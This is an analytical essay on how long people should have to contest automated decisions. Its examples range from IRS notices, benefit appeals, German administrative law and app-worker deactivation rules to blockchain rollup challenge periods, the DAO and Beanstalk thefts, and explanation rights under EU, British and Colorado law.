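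None of this changes who has the money during the window or what happens if the taxpayer doesn't respond. The IRS still assesses first, and the taxpayer still has 60 days. Peters also objects that the Act provides no clear remedy when the IRS sends a defective notice. A taxpayer who discovers the defect after the deadline may have to pay in full and sue for a refund. She can instead raise it at a collection hearing, but not if the IRS only reduced her refund, because then there is no debt to collect. A rule that a defective notice does not start the 60 days would fix this and put little burden on an agency that follows the law.

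(Peters reads the Act as making an IRS employee responsible for reviewing each taxpayer's file. Its text contains no such duty, so the IRS can go on generating these notices automatically.)

Somebody must process people's objections, even if the notices are perfect. Current Federal Tax Developments reports that the IRS had 3.8 million unprocessed letters and amended returns in April 2025, and mentions delays in reviewing replies to math error notices. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2026) wants the IRS to confirm receipt of electronic requests immediately, so that people can prove they met the deadline, and to publish how long abatements take.

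### Paying first and arguing later

A taxpayer who misses the 60-day deadline usually has to pay the tax, file a refund claim and, if the IRS refuses it, sue in a federal district court or the Court of Federal Claims. The IRS issued about 637,000 notices refusing refund claims in whole or in part in fiscal year 2025.

After such a refusal, she has two years to file a lawsuit or receive her money. She can ask the IRS's appeals office to review the case, but this doesn't extend the deadline, and an appeal took 337 days on average. If she spends fourteen months finding records and an adviser before she appeals, an average review will finish about a month too late. The law then forbids the IRS to pay her, even if the appeals office agrees that she was right.

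She and the IRS can agree to extend the deadline with Form 907. But neither the form nor the refusal notice has clear instructions on how to request an extension or where to send the request, and the Taxpayer Advocate Service reports that some IRS employees may not know the option exists. In April 2026 the IRS began warning people of the approaching deadline and offering a simpler extension, but only for Employee Retention Credit claims. The Taxpayer Advocate Service wants better guidance, deadline tracking and an electronic form for everyone else.

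These would help, but pausing the time limit while an appeal is pending would be simpler. At present the agency's own delay can wipe out what it owes. Any remedy that comes after a decision takes effect should at least ensure that the reviewer's delay can't defeat the claim.

### Continued benefits and the duty to repay

Medicaid and food assistance usually attach a condition to the protective design. Federal Medicaid regulations generally require a state to send notice at least ten days before it ends or reduces a person's coverage. If the person requests a hearing before the change takes effect, the state normally has to continue the coverage until the decision. The woman in California who objected on 20 March to a cancellation due on 31 March would therefore keep her prescriptions while the reviewer worked on her case until June.

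An exception could still apply to her. If the hearing shows that the only issue is one of federal or state law or policy, the state may end her coverage before the decision, provided it promptly tells her in writing. Her complaint that no law required her to renew raises a question of law. The exception makes sense when a legislature has abolished a benefit and a hearing could change nothing. But it works badly for software, because a programmer's mistake about the law can look just like a change in policy.

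Food assistance works similarly. A household that asks for a hearing within the notice period, which is at least ten days, keeps receiving payments at the old amount unless it declines them. But these payments last only until the end of its certification period, the time for which the agency has already approved it. A household that the software wrongly rejects at renewal no longer has an approval in effect, so it may have to appeal without any payments.

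People who lose an appeal may have to repay benefits they received during it. The Medicaid regulations allow a state to recover the cost of services that it provided only because of the appeal, and the food assistance rules require the agency to claim the overpayment. A household that receives $300 a month during a four-month appeal would owe $1,200 if it lost.

Financially, this is a loan for the length of the dispute. A household that wins has its money when it needs it, and one that loses repays money it would never have received under provisional effect. Requiring repayment partly answers Justice Black's complaint in *Goldberg* about paying people who could never return the money, although suing a family with no savings may recover very little.

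The prospect of a debt can still frighten people who are right but unsure of winning. The fear is worse with health coverage, because one hospital stay can cost more than years of food assistance and patients can't know in advance how much they might owe. A state could reduce this fear by telling people the likely sum, or by not recovering the money from anyone who appealed in good faith. The second option would cost the state money and encourage some weak appeals.

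### Germany's default

Under section 80 of Germany's Code of Administrative Court Procedure, an objection or court action against a burdensome official decision generally suspends its effect. If an authority withdraws a shopkeeper's licence and she objects in time, she can normally stay open until the dispute ends.

The exceptions are large. Taxes and other public charges remain payable during the dispute, and police orders that cannot wait remain binding. Legislation can remove the suspensive effect for other kinds of decision. An authority can also order immediate execution in a particular case if the public interest or someone's overriding private interest requires it, but it normally has to justify the order in writing. The person affected can still ask a court to suspend the decision.

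This arrangement determines who has to act quickly. Under the general rule, the shopkeeper files her objection and keeps her shop open, and the authority must find a reason to close it sooner. Under an exception, she has to persuade a court while her shop is closed.

Germany exempts tax demands from its rule that a challenge suspends a decision, whereas the United States gives people who dispute a tax deficiency some of its strongest protection. The nature of tax doesn't dictate either choice, because a government that charges interest and can collect effectively loses little by waiting, and one that promptly repays what it took by mistake can more easily justify collecting first.

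Suspending a decision to refuse a first application for a benefit doesn't help the applicant, because she has no existing payments to preserve. In Germany, she has to ask the court for a separate interim order.

### Job applicants and app workers

Private companies also make decisions that are hard to undo, and American law sometimes requires them to give a warning first. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer who intends to reject an applicant because of a background report from an outside company must first give her a copy of the report and a description of her rights. If the report lists the convictions of someone else with the same name, she has a chance to say so before the employer decides.

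The statute does not specify how long the employer must then wait, and many employers allow about five business days. But the company that compiled the report generally has 30 days to investigate a dispute, and the employer has no duty to keep the job open until it finishes, so the applicant may get the record corrected only after someone else has started work. Advance notice without suspensive effect helps her mainly when the mistake is obvious enough to settle with a phone call.

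Seattle has applied the same idea to app-based workers. Since January 2025, a city ordinance has generally required companies to give workers 14 days' notice before deactivating them (shutting them out of the app), except in cases of egregious misconduct. A delivery driver can therefore keep earning while she collects evidence that a customer's complaint was false. The exception is reasonable for an allegation of assault, but a company that interpreted it loosely could avoid giving notice in the cases where workers most need to reply. Uber and Instacart challenged the ordinance in federal court, partly on free speech grounds, and the district judge declined to block it at the start of the case.

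## Setting the length of the window

A window has to be long enough for the affected person to receive the notice, understand it, gather evidence and file a challenge, but each added day also delays correct decisions. A Seattle delivery driver gets 14 days' notice before a company deactivates her, an American taxpayer gets 60 days to object to a math error notice, and payment systems hold some suspicious transfers for one to 72 hours.

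Suppose software ends a man's benefits because it overestimates his wages. The letter telling him takes four days to arrive, and he opens it two days later. He then spends three days finding out what it means, nine getting a payslip from a former employer and one filing his challenge. The whole process takes 19 days, and a 14-day window closes before he has the payslip. But if the agency accepts a bare objection and lets him send the evidence later, he needs only ten days. So an agency can often shorten the window safely by asking for less at the start.

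### A formula for the best length

Some people will file faster than he does and others more slowly. A simple model gives the share of wrong decisions that somebody stops within a window of w days as:

**r = s·(1 − e^(−w/τ))**

Here s is the share of wrong decisions that people would ever challenge, even with no deadline, and τ (tau) is the average number of days they take to file. The curve rises steeply and then flattens. After τ days, 63% of the eventual challengers have filed, and after 3τ days, 95% have. The harm from waiting keeps growing at the same rate, because each extra day delays every correct decision by another day.

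Putting this r into the earlier net-benefit formula shows where to stop. At length w, one more day prevents losses of (p·s·L/τ)·e^(−w/τ) per decision and costs (1 − p)·d. The best length is where these are equal:

**w\* = τ·ln( p·s·L / (τ·d·(1 − p)) )**

In the earlier example, 20% of decisions are wrong, stopping a wrong one saves $2,000, and delaying a correct one costs $10 a day. If people would eventually challenge 60% of the errors and take ten days on average to do so, w\* is 10 × ln(240/80), or about 11 days.

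| Window | Errors stopped | Losses avoided | Cost of delay | Net benefit after $36 for reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 16% | $62 | $24 | +$2 |
| 7 days | 30% | $121 | $56 | +$29 |
| 11 days | 40% | $160 | $88 | +$36 |
| 14 days | 45% | $181 | $112 | +$33 |
| 21 days | 53% | $211 | $168 | +$7 |
| 30 days | 57% | $228 | $240 | −$48 |

A 30-day window stops the most errors, but it loses $12 per decision even before the agency pays for reviews. Any window from nine to fourteen days does nearly as well as the best length, w\*, so precision matters much less than the stakes. If a wrong decision costs the person $20,000, w\* rises to 34 days. It also rises to 34 days if the agency cuts the daily cost of waiting to $1.

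The table keeps the cost of reviews fixed at $36, although a longer window will bring more challenges. If take-up follows the same curve and reaches 12% on day ten, the best length drops to about eight days. A designer also has to compare w\* with no wait. When only 10% of decisions are wrong, even the best wait, about three days, loses $32 per decision.

### Slow groups and lost letters

The formula perversely shortens the window for people who need more time. If the average time to challenge doubles to 20 days, w\* falls from eleven days to eight, and at an average of 30 days w\* is zero. The arithmetic is right, because each day of waiting stops fewer errors when people take longer to challenge. But an agency that followed the formula would give the shortest windows to people who are in hospital, need a translator or have no fixed address.

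An average can also hide slower challengers. Suppose half of the eventual challengers take five days on average and the other half take fifteen. The overall average is still ten, but an 11-day window catches 89% of the first group and only 52% of the second. The agency would do better to set the window for the slowest group it means to protect, and then spend money on helping that group file sooner.

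The model also assumes that people file at the highest rate on the first day, before a posted letter would arrive. If delivery takes five days, the best window becomes 16 days. The extra days cost $40 per decision and turn the gain of $36 into a loss of $4, so a prompt phone call or electronic notice could easily save more than it costs.

A longer window doesn't help people whose letters never arrive. If one letter in ten is lost, s falls from 60% to 54% and the formula gives a slightly shorter window. People who received no letter need a separate right to challenge late. An agency can't learn s and τ just by counting the challenges it receives, because it never sees the ones that would have come after the deadline.

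### Accepting a result unless someone disproves it

The most formal work on window length concerns blockchains, which are public records of transactions that many computers maintain together. Ethereum, one of the most widely used, is expensive to use because all of those computers repeat every calculation. An optimistic rollup does the calculations elsewhere and posts the results to Ethereum, which treats them as correct unless somebody disproves them before the window closes. A customer who wants to move money from the rollup back to Ethereum has to wait until then.

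*Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (Berger, Felten and colleagues, 2025) reports that the three largest rollups, Arbitrum, Base and Optimism, held more than $30 billion in February 2025. The waiting period is older than rollups. *Optimistic and Validity Rollups* (Donno, 2022) describes an earlier design, Plasma, which usually allowed seven days to dispute a withdrawal. In one of the paper's examples, Alice pays Bob and then tries to withdraw the same money. Bob can stop her by showing that she has already spent it, but if he is offline, she succeeds.

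*A Secure Sequencer and Data Availability Committee for Rollups (Extended Version)* (Capretto, Ceresa et al., 2025) explains how a dispute works. Suppose a thief posts a result that credits him with $10 million he doesn't own. He has to deposit a bond with it. Anyone who reruns the transactions and gets a different result can challenge him by depositing a bond too.

Repeating the whole calculation on Ethereum would defeat the purpose of the rollup, so the two sides narrow their disagreement. Each states what the rollup's records looked like halfway through the calculation. If they agree about that point, the error is in the second half; otherwise it is in the first. They keep splitting the disputed part in the same way until one computing instruction is left, which takes about 40 rounds for a calculation of a trillion steps. A program on Ethereum carries out that instruction and declares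 a winner, and the loser forfeits the bond. This procedure is called a fraud proof. One honest challenger who plays correctly can always win, however many people back the false claim.

The bonds are large. Posting a result on Arbitrum requires a bond of 3,600 ether, Ethereum's currency, and fighting a dispute to the end requires another 1,110 ether, according to the *BoLD FAQ* for Arbitrum's dispute system. Honest parties get their bonds back, and people who can't afford a bond alone can pool their money.

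### Where the seven days come from

A dispute takes less than a day to play out. *Optimistic rollups, the challenge period and strong censorship attacks*, by the rollup-rating organisation L2BEAT, attributes the rest of the week-long window to the risk that someone blocks the challenger's messages. A group controlling most of the computers that approve Ethereum's blocks could keep out every challenge until the deadline passed. The only remedy is a hard fork, in which the other participants switch to a new version of the software that excludes the attackers. L2BEAT allows one day to detect the attack, five to agree on and carry out the fork, and one to play out the dispute.

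The five days are an assumption. L2BEAT knows of no precise earlier discussion of how such a fork would work. Participants in a November call held by the L2 Interop Working Group (2025) doubted that Ethereum could rely on one, and some proposed drills to test whether it could.

Rollups that settle disputes over several rounds give each side its own clock, as in chess. A side's clock runs only when that side has to move, so an attacker can't use up the challenger's time by stalling. But the attacker can use it up by blocking her moves, because her clock keeps running while a move is blocked. If she has about 35 moves to make in seven days, she loses if the attacker can delay each one by roughly five hours.

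### What it costs to block a challenge

An attacker without a majority could try bribery. Ethereum adds a block of transactions every 12 seconds, and a different operator chooses each block's contents. Berger and colleagues model a contest in which the honest side offers the operator a fee to include its next move, and the attacker sees the offer and can pay the operator more to leave the move out.

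Let the window contain T blocks and let the honest side need N moves. Its best plan is to divide its budget D evenly and offer D/N every time. The attacker can afford to let N − 1 moves through, but has to match the offer in all of the other T − N + 1 blocks. With a budget of A, the attacker therefore wins only if:

**A ≥ D·(T − N + 1)/N**

A week has about 50,000 blocks, and Berger and colleagues assume that an honest party on Arbitrum needs at most 60 moves. With those figures, an attacker has to spend about $832 for every dollar in the defender's budget. An attacker willing to spend $10 billion, roughly what there was to steal, would fail against a defender with $12 million.

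About 2% of the operators don't take bribes, because they use standard software that ranks transactions by fee. The attacker has to fill their entire blocks with expensive transactions, which cuts the defender's requirement to $5.6 million. Under a proposed change to Ethereum, a committee of around 20 operators could each insist on including a transaction, and the requirement would fall below $1 million.

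Under the same formula, a defender with a one-day window (7,200 blocks) would need about $84 million against the same thief, seven times as much as with a one-week window.

Three of the four authors work at Offchain Labs, which develops Arbitrum, but some of their assumptions favour the attacker, who always sees the defender's offer first. More seriously, they model only a single dispute. On the working group's call, a researcher from L2BEAT pointed out that an attacker could post a thousand false results at once, and that a defender who wins gets the bonds back but not the fees spent on getting moves through.

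### Users who won't wait

Many customers avoid the week-long wait by paying an intermediary, who gives them the money on Ethereum immediately and collects it from the rollup when the window closes. Others use services in which a few key-holders control their money. Ellie Davidson, a participant in the call, argued that the long window can therefore reduce people's actual security, because they avoid it by using services they have to trust.

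The wait is expensive for intermediaries too. Another participant estimated that a small rollup needs about $30 million in reserves to support fast withdrawals with a seven-day window, and about $4 million with a one-day window. Whether customers would pay less with a shorter window depends on how much money enters the rollup compared with how much leaves. If the amounts are equal, an intermediary can pay one customer with another's deposit and hardly needs the slow route. Professional traders on the call said they would still avoid a one-day route because they move money several times a day.

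Designers have begun to shorten the window. L2BEAT's *Stage 1 update* lowers its minimum to five days for rollups in which a committee can still override the software, and keeps it at seven days for rollups without such a committee. The five days include one for bribery attacks and four for network failures. The update also reports that Arbitrum's window had mistakenly been six days and eight hours, because Arbitrum counted blocks and assumed that each took 13 seconds.

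L2BEAT's allowance of one day for bribery looks optimistic. It calculates that a defender would need about $14 million to get a transaction through within a day against an attacker with $100 billion. That is correct for one transaction, but by Berger and colleagues' formula, 60 moves would cost about $840 million. A good solution, suggested by participants in the call, is to keep the time for opening a challenge short and extend the window automatically as soon as one arrives, so that the defender has to win only one expensive contest quickly.

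Base cut its standard window from seven days to five on 25 June 2026, the date given in its *Overview* of the upgrade. According to Base's *Faster Withdrawals*, customers wait only one day when a mathematical proof and a proof from secure hardware support the same result. Arbitrum's developers plan to use mathematical proofs to cut its wait to hours, though Bitcoinist's *Arbitrum ZK Settlement Plan Could Cut Withdrawals From Days To Hours* reported that the change still needed a vote.

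### Why would anyone check?

All of this assumes that somebody is checking. *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (Landis, 2023) models the verifier's dilemma. If nobody cheats, checking costs money and never earns a reward, so people stop checking, and cheating then becomes profitable.

In one of Landis's examples, both sides put up equal bonds, a successful theft is worth 24 times the bond, and a check costs a twenty-fourth of it. With a bond of $2,400, a check costs $100 and catching a thief earns $1,200, half of his bond. Checking is worthwhile only if at least one result in twelve is false. Cheating is worthwhile if more than one result in 25 goes unchecked. Neither perfect honesty nor constant checking can last, so some fraud continues. (Landis calculates that about 30% of results would be false, but at that rate a checker would gain by checking every time, so the fraud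 would not stay so high. The stable rate for these numbers is about 8%.)

In practice, people have other reasons to check. Landis acknowledges that large traders and companies that build on a rollup need an accurate copy of its records anyway. Computing is also cheap, and Arbitrum puts the cost of the heaviest part of a dispute at about $2.50.

A bigger reward for challengers is a flawed remedy because a thief can collect it himself. *Hollow Victory* (Lee, 2025) describes a proposer who challenges his own false claim through a second account. If the winner receives 90% of a $1 million bond, getting caught costs him only $100,000. He can also auction the right to win the dispute first, and rival challengers will bid nearly the whole reward. For this reason, Arbitrum gives defenders only 1% of the confiscated bonds and lets its token holders vote on how to use the rest.

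*(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols* (Lee, Nguyen and Lee, 2025) proves that rewarding only the first winner can't guarantee that honest challengers cover their costs if challengers can pay to go first. It recommends splitting the reward among all valid challengers and destroying part of the bond. Splitting the reward makes it pointless to pay for first place, but under the paper's conditions the total reward must still grow with the number of challengers. If each of 100 people spends $50 on checking and $200 on pursuing the dispute, the shared reward has to reach $25,000. A fair lottery for a single prize would need only $5,200, because only the winner would have to pursue the dispute.

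Landis also considers random official checks. With the numbers above, they would have to cover more than 96% of results to deter a thief, which saves almost nothing over checking every result. Planting mistakes for checkers to find is cheaper, provided the checkers can't guess where the mistakes are.

There is very little evidence from real disputes. Chainscore Labs' *Optimistic rollups and challenge operations*, a vendor's article, claims without data that nobody has ever won a fraud challenge on Arbitrum's main network, and credits the deterrent effect of the bonds. Even if nobody has, the bonds may not be the reason, because Arbitrum let only approved parties challenge results until February 2025 and a known company had little reason to post false ones. Lee writes, also without figures, that people often file just one challenge at first. The models show which designs could fail, but nobody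 has measured how many false results a week-long window would stop.

### Two thefts and two delays

Blockchain projects also delay decisions that their members make by voting, and two large thefts show how much the position of the delay matters.

The DAO was an investment fund on Ethereum whose members voted on what to finance. In June 2016 an attacker used a programming error to move about 3.6 million ether, then worth some $50 million, into a separate fund. The DAO's code kept the attacker from starting to withdraw it for about four weeks. Ethereum's developers used the time to propose one remedy, find a flaw in it, and debate another. On 20 July, 33 days after the theft, most of the network adopted a hard fork that returned the money to investors. A minority objected to rewriting a completed transaction and kept the old version, now called Ethereum Classic.

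The holding period worked because it came after the suspicious act and because people had a remedy, though a contentious one. It also casts doubt on L2BEAT's estimate that Ethereum could organise a fork in five days, as one reply to its article points out.

Beanstalk, a project that issued a digital currency meant to be worth one dollar, had a delay before a proposal's approval but none afterward, so nobody had time to contest an approved proposal before it took effect. Under its emergency rule, a proposal could take effect one day after somebody submitted it if two-thirds of the votes supported it. In April 2022 an attacker submitted a proposal to transfer the project's funds to himself and waited a day. He then borrowed about $1 billion, used it to obtain the necessary votes, approved the proposal, took the money and repaid the loan, all in a single transaction. The project lost about $180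 million.

Members could have read the proposal during that day, but the votes that later approved it did not yet exist. A day's delay between the vote and the transfer would have let members see that the theft had been approved while they could still respond. Counting only votes that people held before the proposal appeared would also have stopped the theft.

### From rollups to benefit offices

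An agency can pause a person's time limit while it reviews her case, as the IRS could with its two-year limit on refunds. It can also set a short deadline for opening a dispute, as long as a bare objection is enough to open one and the person gets more time afterwards to submit evidence.

Most of a rollup's week-long challenge window exists in case challenges can't get through. Objections to a benefit office's decisions can also be blocked, even without bribery, because the agency runs the phone line and website that people need in order to object. If the website fails for three days, the agency should extend everyone's deadline by at least three days, without making each person prove that she tried to use it. An agency could also adapt Base's rule and justify a shorter wait when two independent records support a termination, provided that one isn't a copy of the other.

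Relying on one honest challenger is harder for agency decisions than for rollups. Anyone can rerun a rollup's transactions, and one successful challenge protects every customer. When an agency gets someone's wages wrong, that person may be the only one who knows, and their challenge does nothing for the next person with a wrong wage figure. A mistake in a coded rule is closer to the rollup case. If a legal aid group could challenge the rule for everyone affected, correcting it would not depend on thousands of people each opening a letter in time.

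Bonds suit people with capital, but requiring a benefit claimant to deposit money before objecting would exclude many of those with the most to lose. The duty to repay benefits after a failed appeal already has some of that effect. A program also cannot settle whether someone is too ill to work by executing one instruction, but the two sides can still save time by narrowing the dispute to a particular wage, date or medical finding.

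A rollup's window also protects only against errors that a checker can find within a few days. Yee, Song and colleagues (2022) note in *Shades of Finality and Layer 2 Scaling* that blockchain communities have used hard forks to undo disasters even after transactions became final. They compare the point after which a transaction can no longer be undone this way to a statute of limitations. Agencies need a similar second limit, much later than the challenge deadline. Until that limit, they should have to reopen old cases if a coded rule turns out to be wrong, as Colorado's did.

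## Telling people enough to mount a challenge

To use a challenge window, people need to know what the agency has decided, what will change and when, which facts and which rule the agency relied on, where it got the facts, and how to object and by what date.

Suppose the man whose wages the software overestimated receives $280 a month in food assistance, and the agency sends him this letter:

> We have reviewed your case. You no longer meet the programme's income requirements and your assistance will end. For information about your rights, visit our website.

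He learns that he will lose his payments because of his income, but not when, which month the agency looked at, or what the limit is. He can reply that he disagrees, if he finds the right web page in time, but he has to guess what evidence to send. A better letter about the same decision might look like this:

> **Your food assistance of $280 a month will stop on 1 July. You have until 30 June to object.** Our computer system made this decision on 1 June. No member of staff checked it. The income limit for one person is $1,900 a month (section 12 of the programme rules). We have your April income as $2,340, made up of $1,170 from Hartley Foods and $1,170 from Hartley Foods Inc. Both figures come from the state wage database. You can object by phone, online, by post or at any of our offices. You do not have to send evidence yet. If you object by 30 June, your payments will continue until we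 decide, but you may have to repay them if you lose. You can also ask for a free copy of your file.

He can now see that the agency has counted one job twice.

| Possible objection | With the first letter | With the second letter |
|---|---|---|
| "You counted one job twice" | He can't see the figures | He can see both entries |
| "I left that job in May" | He doesn't know which month counted | He knows it was April |
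| "My daughter lives with me" | He doesn't know that household size matters | He sees that the limit is for one person |
| "The rules set no such limit" | He has no rule to look up | He or an adviser can check section 12 |
| "I objected in time" | He doesn't know the deadline | He knows it is 30 June |

Without the second letter, he might never have thought to mention his daughter.

An agency can include the figures and the rule behind a decision in its letter only if its software records them, which Colorado's benefits system did not do. People may not finish a long letter, so the decision and the deadline should come first. A letter that states the recipient's income also reveals it to anyone else who opens it.

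If a model had scored him as a likely fraudster, he would also need to know what the score predicts, what his score was, where the cut-off lies, and which facts affected the result most.

### European and British law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. It also gives those people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Two rulings of the EU Court of Justice address who must provide this information and how much.

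In *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21, December 2023), a lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. SCHUFA told the applicant the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the weights secret. It also argued that only the lenders made decisions. The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could be left without an explanation, since the lender usually can't explain the score and the scoring company would have no duty to. Matthew Stewart points out in a 2026 paper, discussed below, that the ruling does not settle whether people may test the scoring system.

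*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025) began when a phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court ruled that the customer had a right to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result.

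Dun & Bradstreet could not refuse disclosure just by calling the information a trade secret. When a company makes that claim, it must give the disputed material to a data protection authority or a court, which decides case by case how much the person may see. This is a sensible compromise, but a challenge window of a few weeks could easily close before that decision. The deadline should therefore pause until the authority or court has ruled.

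Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation, for decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits. Someone significantly affected by such a decision, in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, Article 86 also applies when a human makes the final decision. But the affected person has to ask for the explanation, and Article 86 gives her no right to have the decision changed.

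Under the Act's general timetable, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. But the EU has moved to postpone until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify these systems as high-risk. Until those rules apply, an organisation could argue that Article 86 does not cover any system.

Britain now requires organisations to provide information about each decision without waiting for a request. Its data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), states in its draft guidance *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) that an organisation must explain the outcome in the person's case, and that repeating its general privacy notice is not enough. A rejected borrower, for example, might need to know what data the lender used, what period it covered and which risk factors the system identified. The organisation should also disclose whether another company's data influenced the result, and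 must explain how to object, ideally when it delivers the decision.

This information could help the man with the duplicated job a great deal. But the duty applies only to significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement, so an organisation might avoid it by having an employee take part in each decision. The draft also sets no minimum time for objecting.

### Colorado's thirty days

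Colorado's new law covers more decisions because it applies whenever software materially influences the outcome, even if a person makes the final choice. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a company that makes an adverse decision about something such as a job, a home or a loan has 30 days to describe the decision and the software's role in plain language. It must also explain how to correct personal data and request human review, and offer a simple way to find out the data's sources and the system's name, version and developer.

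The law does not expressly require the company to give reasons, but draft rules published in August would. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require the company to disclose the principal reasons, any effective date, any score that contributed, and the data behind any inference. If information was missing, the company would have to specify what it needed. A company that could not explain how its software had influenced the decision would be breaking the law.

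The draft's sample notices are less helpful than the ones these requirements call for. In one, an organisation refuses help with the costs of buying a home because the applicant's income is above "the program limit of $75,000". She learns the limit but not the income the organisation has on file, so she can't tell whether that figure is wrong. In another, an employer refuses a promotion because of six years of performance scores and a technical test, but gives none of the scores. People can request their data separately, but it would be easier to put the important figures in the first letter, as the MATH Act does by requiring the IRS to identify the exact line of a tax return.

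Thirty days from the decision is also a long time to wait for the disclosure, because nothing in the disclosure duty delays the decision's effect. One of the draft's examples reads "Bank ABC closed your checking account", and the customer could receive that explanation a month after losing access to her money.

The law lets companies withhold trade secrets if they tell the consumer they are doing so. Unlike the EU Court's approach, it does not require them to show the material to a regulator or judge first. It also exempts activities related to fraud prevention, so it does not cover many of the decisions people most want explained.

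The Department of Law revised the draft and adopted final rules on 19 November 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). The AI company xAI is challenging the law in federal court. Under a court order described in Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), the state can't enforce it until 14 days after the judge rules on xAI's expected request to block it.

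The law lists public benefits among the areas it covers, but Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports that the department believes the law does not bind state and local governments. If the department is right, a state agency could still send the man in the example the first letter.

### Where the mistake may be

Standard explanation methods describe how a model behaves, but a mistake in a decision may come from the data the model received, a rule the agency applied, or what the developers trained the model to predict.

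In an example from Huang and Grote, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its out-of-date records show that her debts are too high relative to her income. If the bank tells her that a lower ratio would have got her the loan, she can check her own ratio and discover the mistake. It may be equally true that a larger deposit would have got her the loan, but telling her so wouldn't reveal the error. The bank could more simply show Aisha its records and ask whether they are correct.

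A wrong rule is harder for the person affected to spot, since the model may be following it perfectly. She needs a citation that she or a lawyer can check.

The target can be wrong even if the data and the rule are right. For example, a hospital might choose patients for extra care by their predicted healthcare costs, although costs can be a poor measure of need. Huang and Grote leave it to experts to decide whether to use such a model at all, and Freiesleben and colleagues also set aside disputes about the decision-maker's principles. Experts are better placed to judge a target, but a patient who loses out still needs a way to raise the problem. The notice should therefore name the target, so that the patient or a patients' group can challenge it.

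In *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experts about explanation and contestability, using the case of a welfare recipient flagged by a French fraud-detection algorithm. The experts distinguished individual challenges from collective ones, and stressed that explanations and challenges don't work well if the values they are supposed to protect conflict with the policy behind the system. The sample was small and included no welfare recipients, but the experts' point about policy fits the problem of a bad target.

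### What a counterfactual can prove

Counterfactual explanations, such as "had your income been $5,000 higher, you would have been approved", are easy to generate and understand, and the company doesn't have to reveal how its model works. Huang and Grote add that these explanations can give someone good grounds for a challenge.

Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder, was turned down for low-skilled service jobs after taking personality tests. If he is told that a better test result would have got him an interview, he knows that the test mattered. He still has to show that his illness affected his answers and that it was irrelevant to the work. His good reports from earlier jobs help with the second point, but another applicant given the same explanation might have no such reports.

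Freiesleben and colleagues are more sceptical. Suppose a lender rejects a woman but would approve an otherwise identical applicant who earns $50 more. She thinks such similar people should get the same answer. Even if she is right, the mistake could be approving the other applicant rather than rejecting her. And sometimes similar applicants should get different answers, as when one is 17 and the other is 18 and legally able to borrow.

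They prove similar limits for two other common tools. LIME estimates whether each fact raises or lowers the score for people like her, and Anchors searches for a few facts that almost always determine the model's answer. Most models make mistakes somewhere, so a surprising result from either tool gives the lender little reason to reverse her rejection.

Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions. Huang and Grote call a decision contestable if a layperson has enough information to demand a review, while Freiesleben and colleagues require the decision to be incorrect. A suspicious counterfactual may therefore make a decision contestable under the first definition but not the second.

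The sceptical argument is also about accuracy, so it has less force against challenges that allege discrimination. If an employer would have interviewed Kenji had he been white, Kenji can object to the employer's reliance on his race without proving that he would have been good at the job.

For accuracy, Freiesleben and colleagues recommend telling people how often equally good models disagree about them. Suppose a lender trains 100 such models, and 30 would approve an applicant while 70 would reject her. One of the two groups must be wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. That is a good reason for a person to review her case, but it does not show that she should get the loan, because the 30 that would approve her may be the ones that are wrong.

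Freiesleben and colleagues also want people to be able to enter corrected facts and see whether the result changes, and to submit facts that the model never considered. If software flags a student's work as cheating, she could send in her earlier drafts. They say the GDPR arguably already gives people rights to all of this. That is plausible for people's rights to their own data and to put their case, but a right to results from 99 other models goes well beyond anything the EU Court has required.

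### Evidence as well as explanation

An applicant who is told that her risk score was 0.73 has an explanation of sorts, but she can't check the score. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) treats this as one of five ways a challenge can fail.

| Failure | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity | A company rejects an application without a reason | Give reasons |
| Explanation without evidence | A lender cites "insufficient credit history" but the applicant can't check it | Give access to evidence |
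| Evidence without a forum | A platform removes a post and offers no appeal | Create an appeal |
| A forum without standards | Reviewers can decide however they like | Publish standards |
| Standards without remedies | A credit bureau admits an error but leaves it on file | Require correction |

The first letter to the man with the duplicated job explains the decision without giving evidence, since it cites his income as the reason but includes no figures. The second gives him enough evidence to dispute the decision, but he still depends on the agency for the last three remedies.

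Stewart also examined 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions between 2012 and 2025. Among those that had ended, challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 cases where they had at least some access to evidence, and in one of the 11 where they had none. Better explanations made almost no difference. The four challengers who received detailed explanations but no evidence all lost.

These figures probably exaggerate the value of evidence. Lawyers tend to take cases they can prove, and Stewart acknowledges that challengers with strong cases may both obtain evidence and win. In borderline cases, he counted challengers as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system. Challengers who can do that would probably win more often anyway. He also coded all the cases himself, and his tables are inconsistent on whether ten or twelve challengers without evidence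 lost.

He argues that evidence is necessary but not sufficient, citing six failed lawsuits against online platforms. By his account, the challengers had full access to evidence and lost because American law shields platforms from liability for what users post. That shield exists, but courts dismissed several of these lawsuits, including *Force v. Facebook* and *Herrick v. Grindr*, before the stage at which companies normally have to hand over evidence. We can therefore learn little from these cases about what full access achieves.

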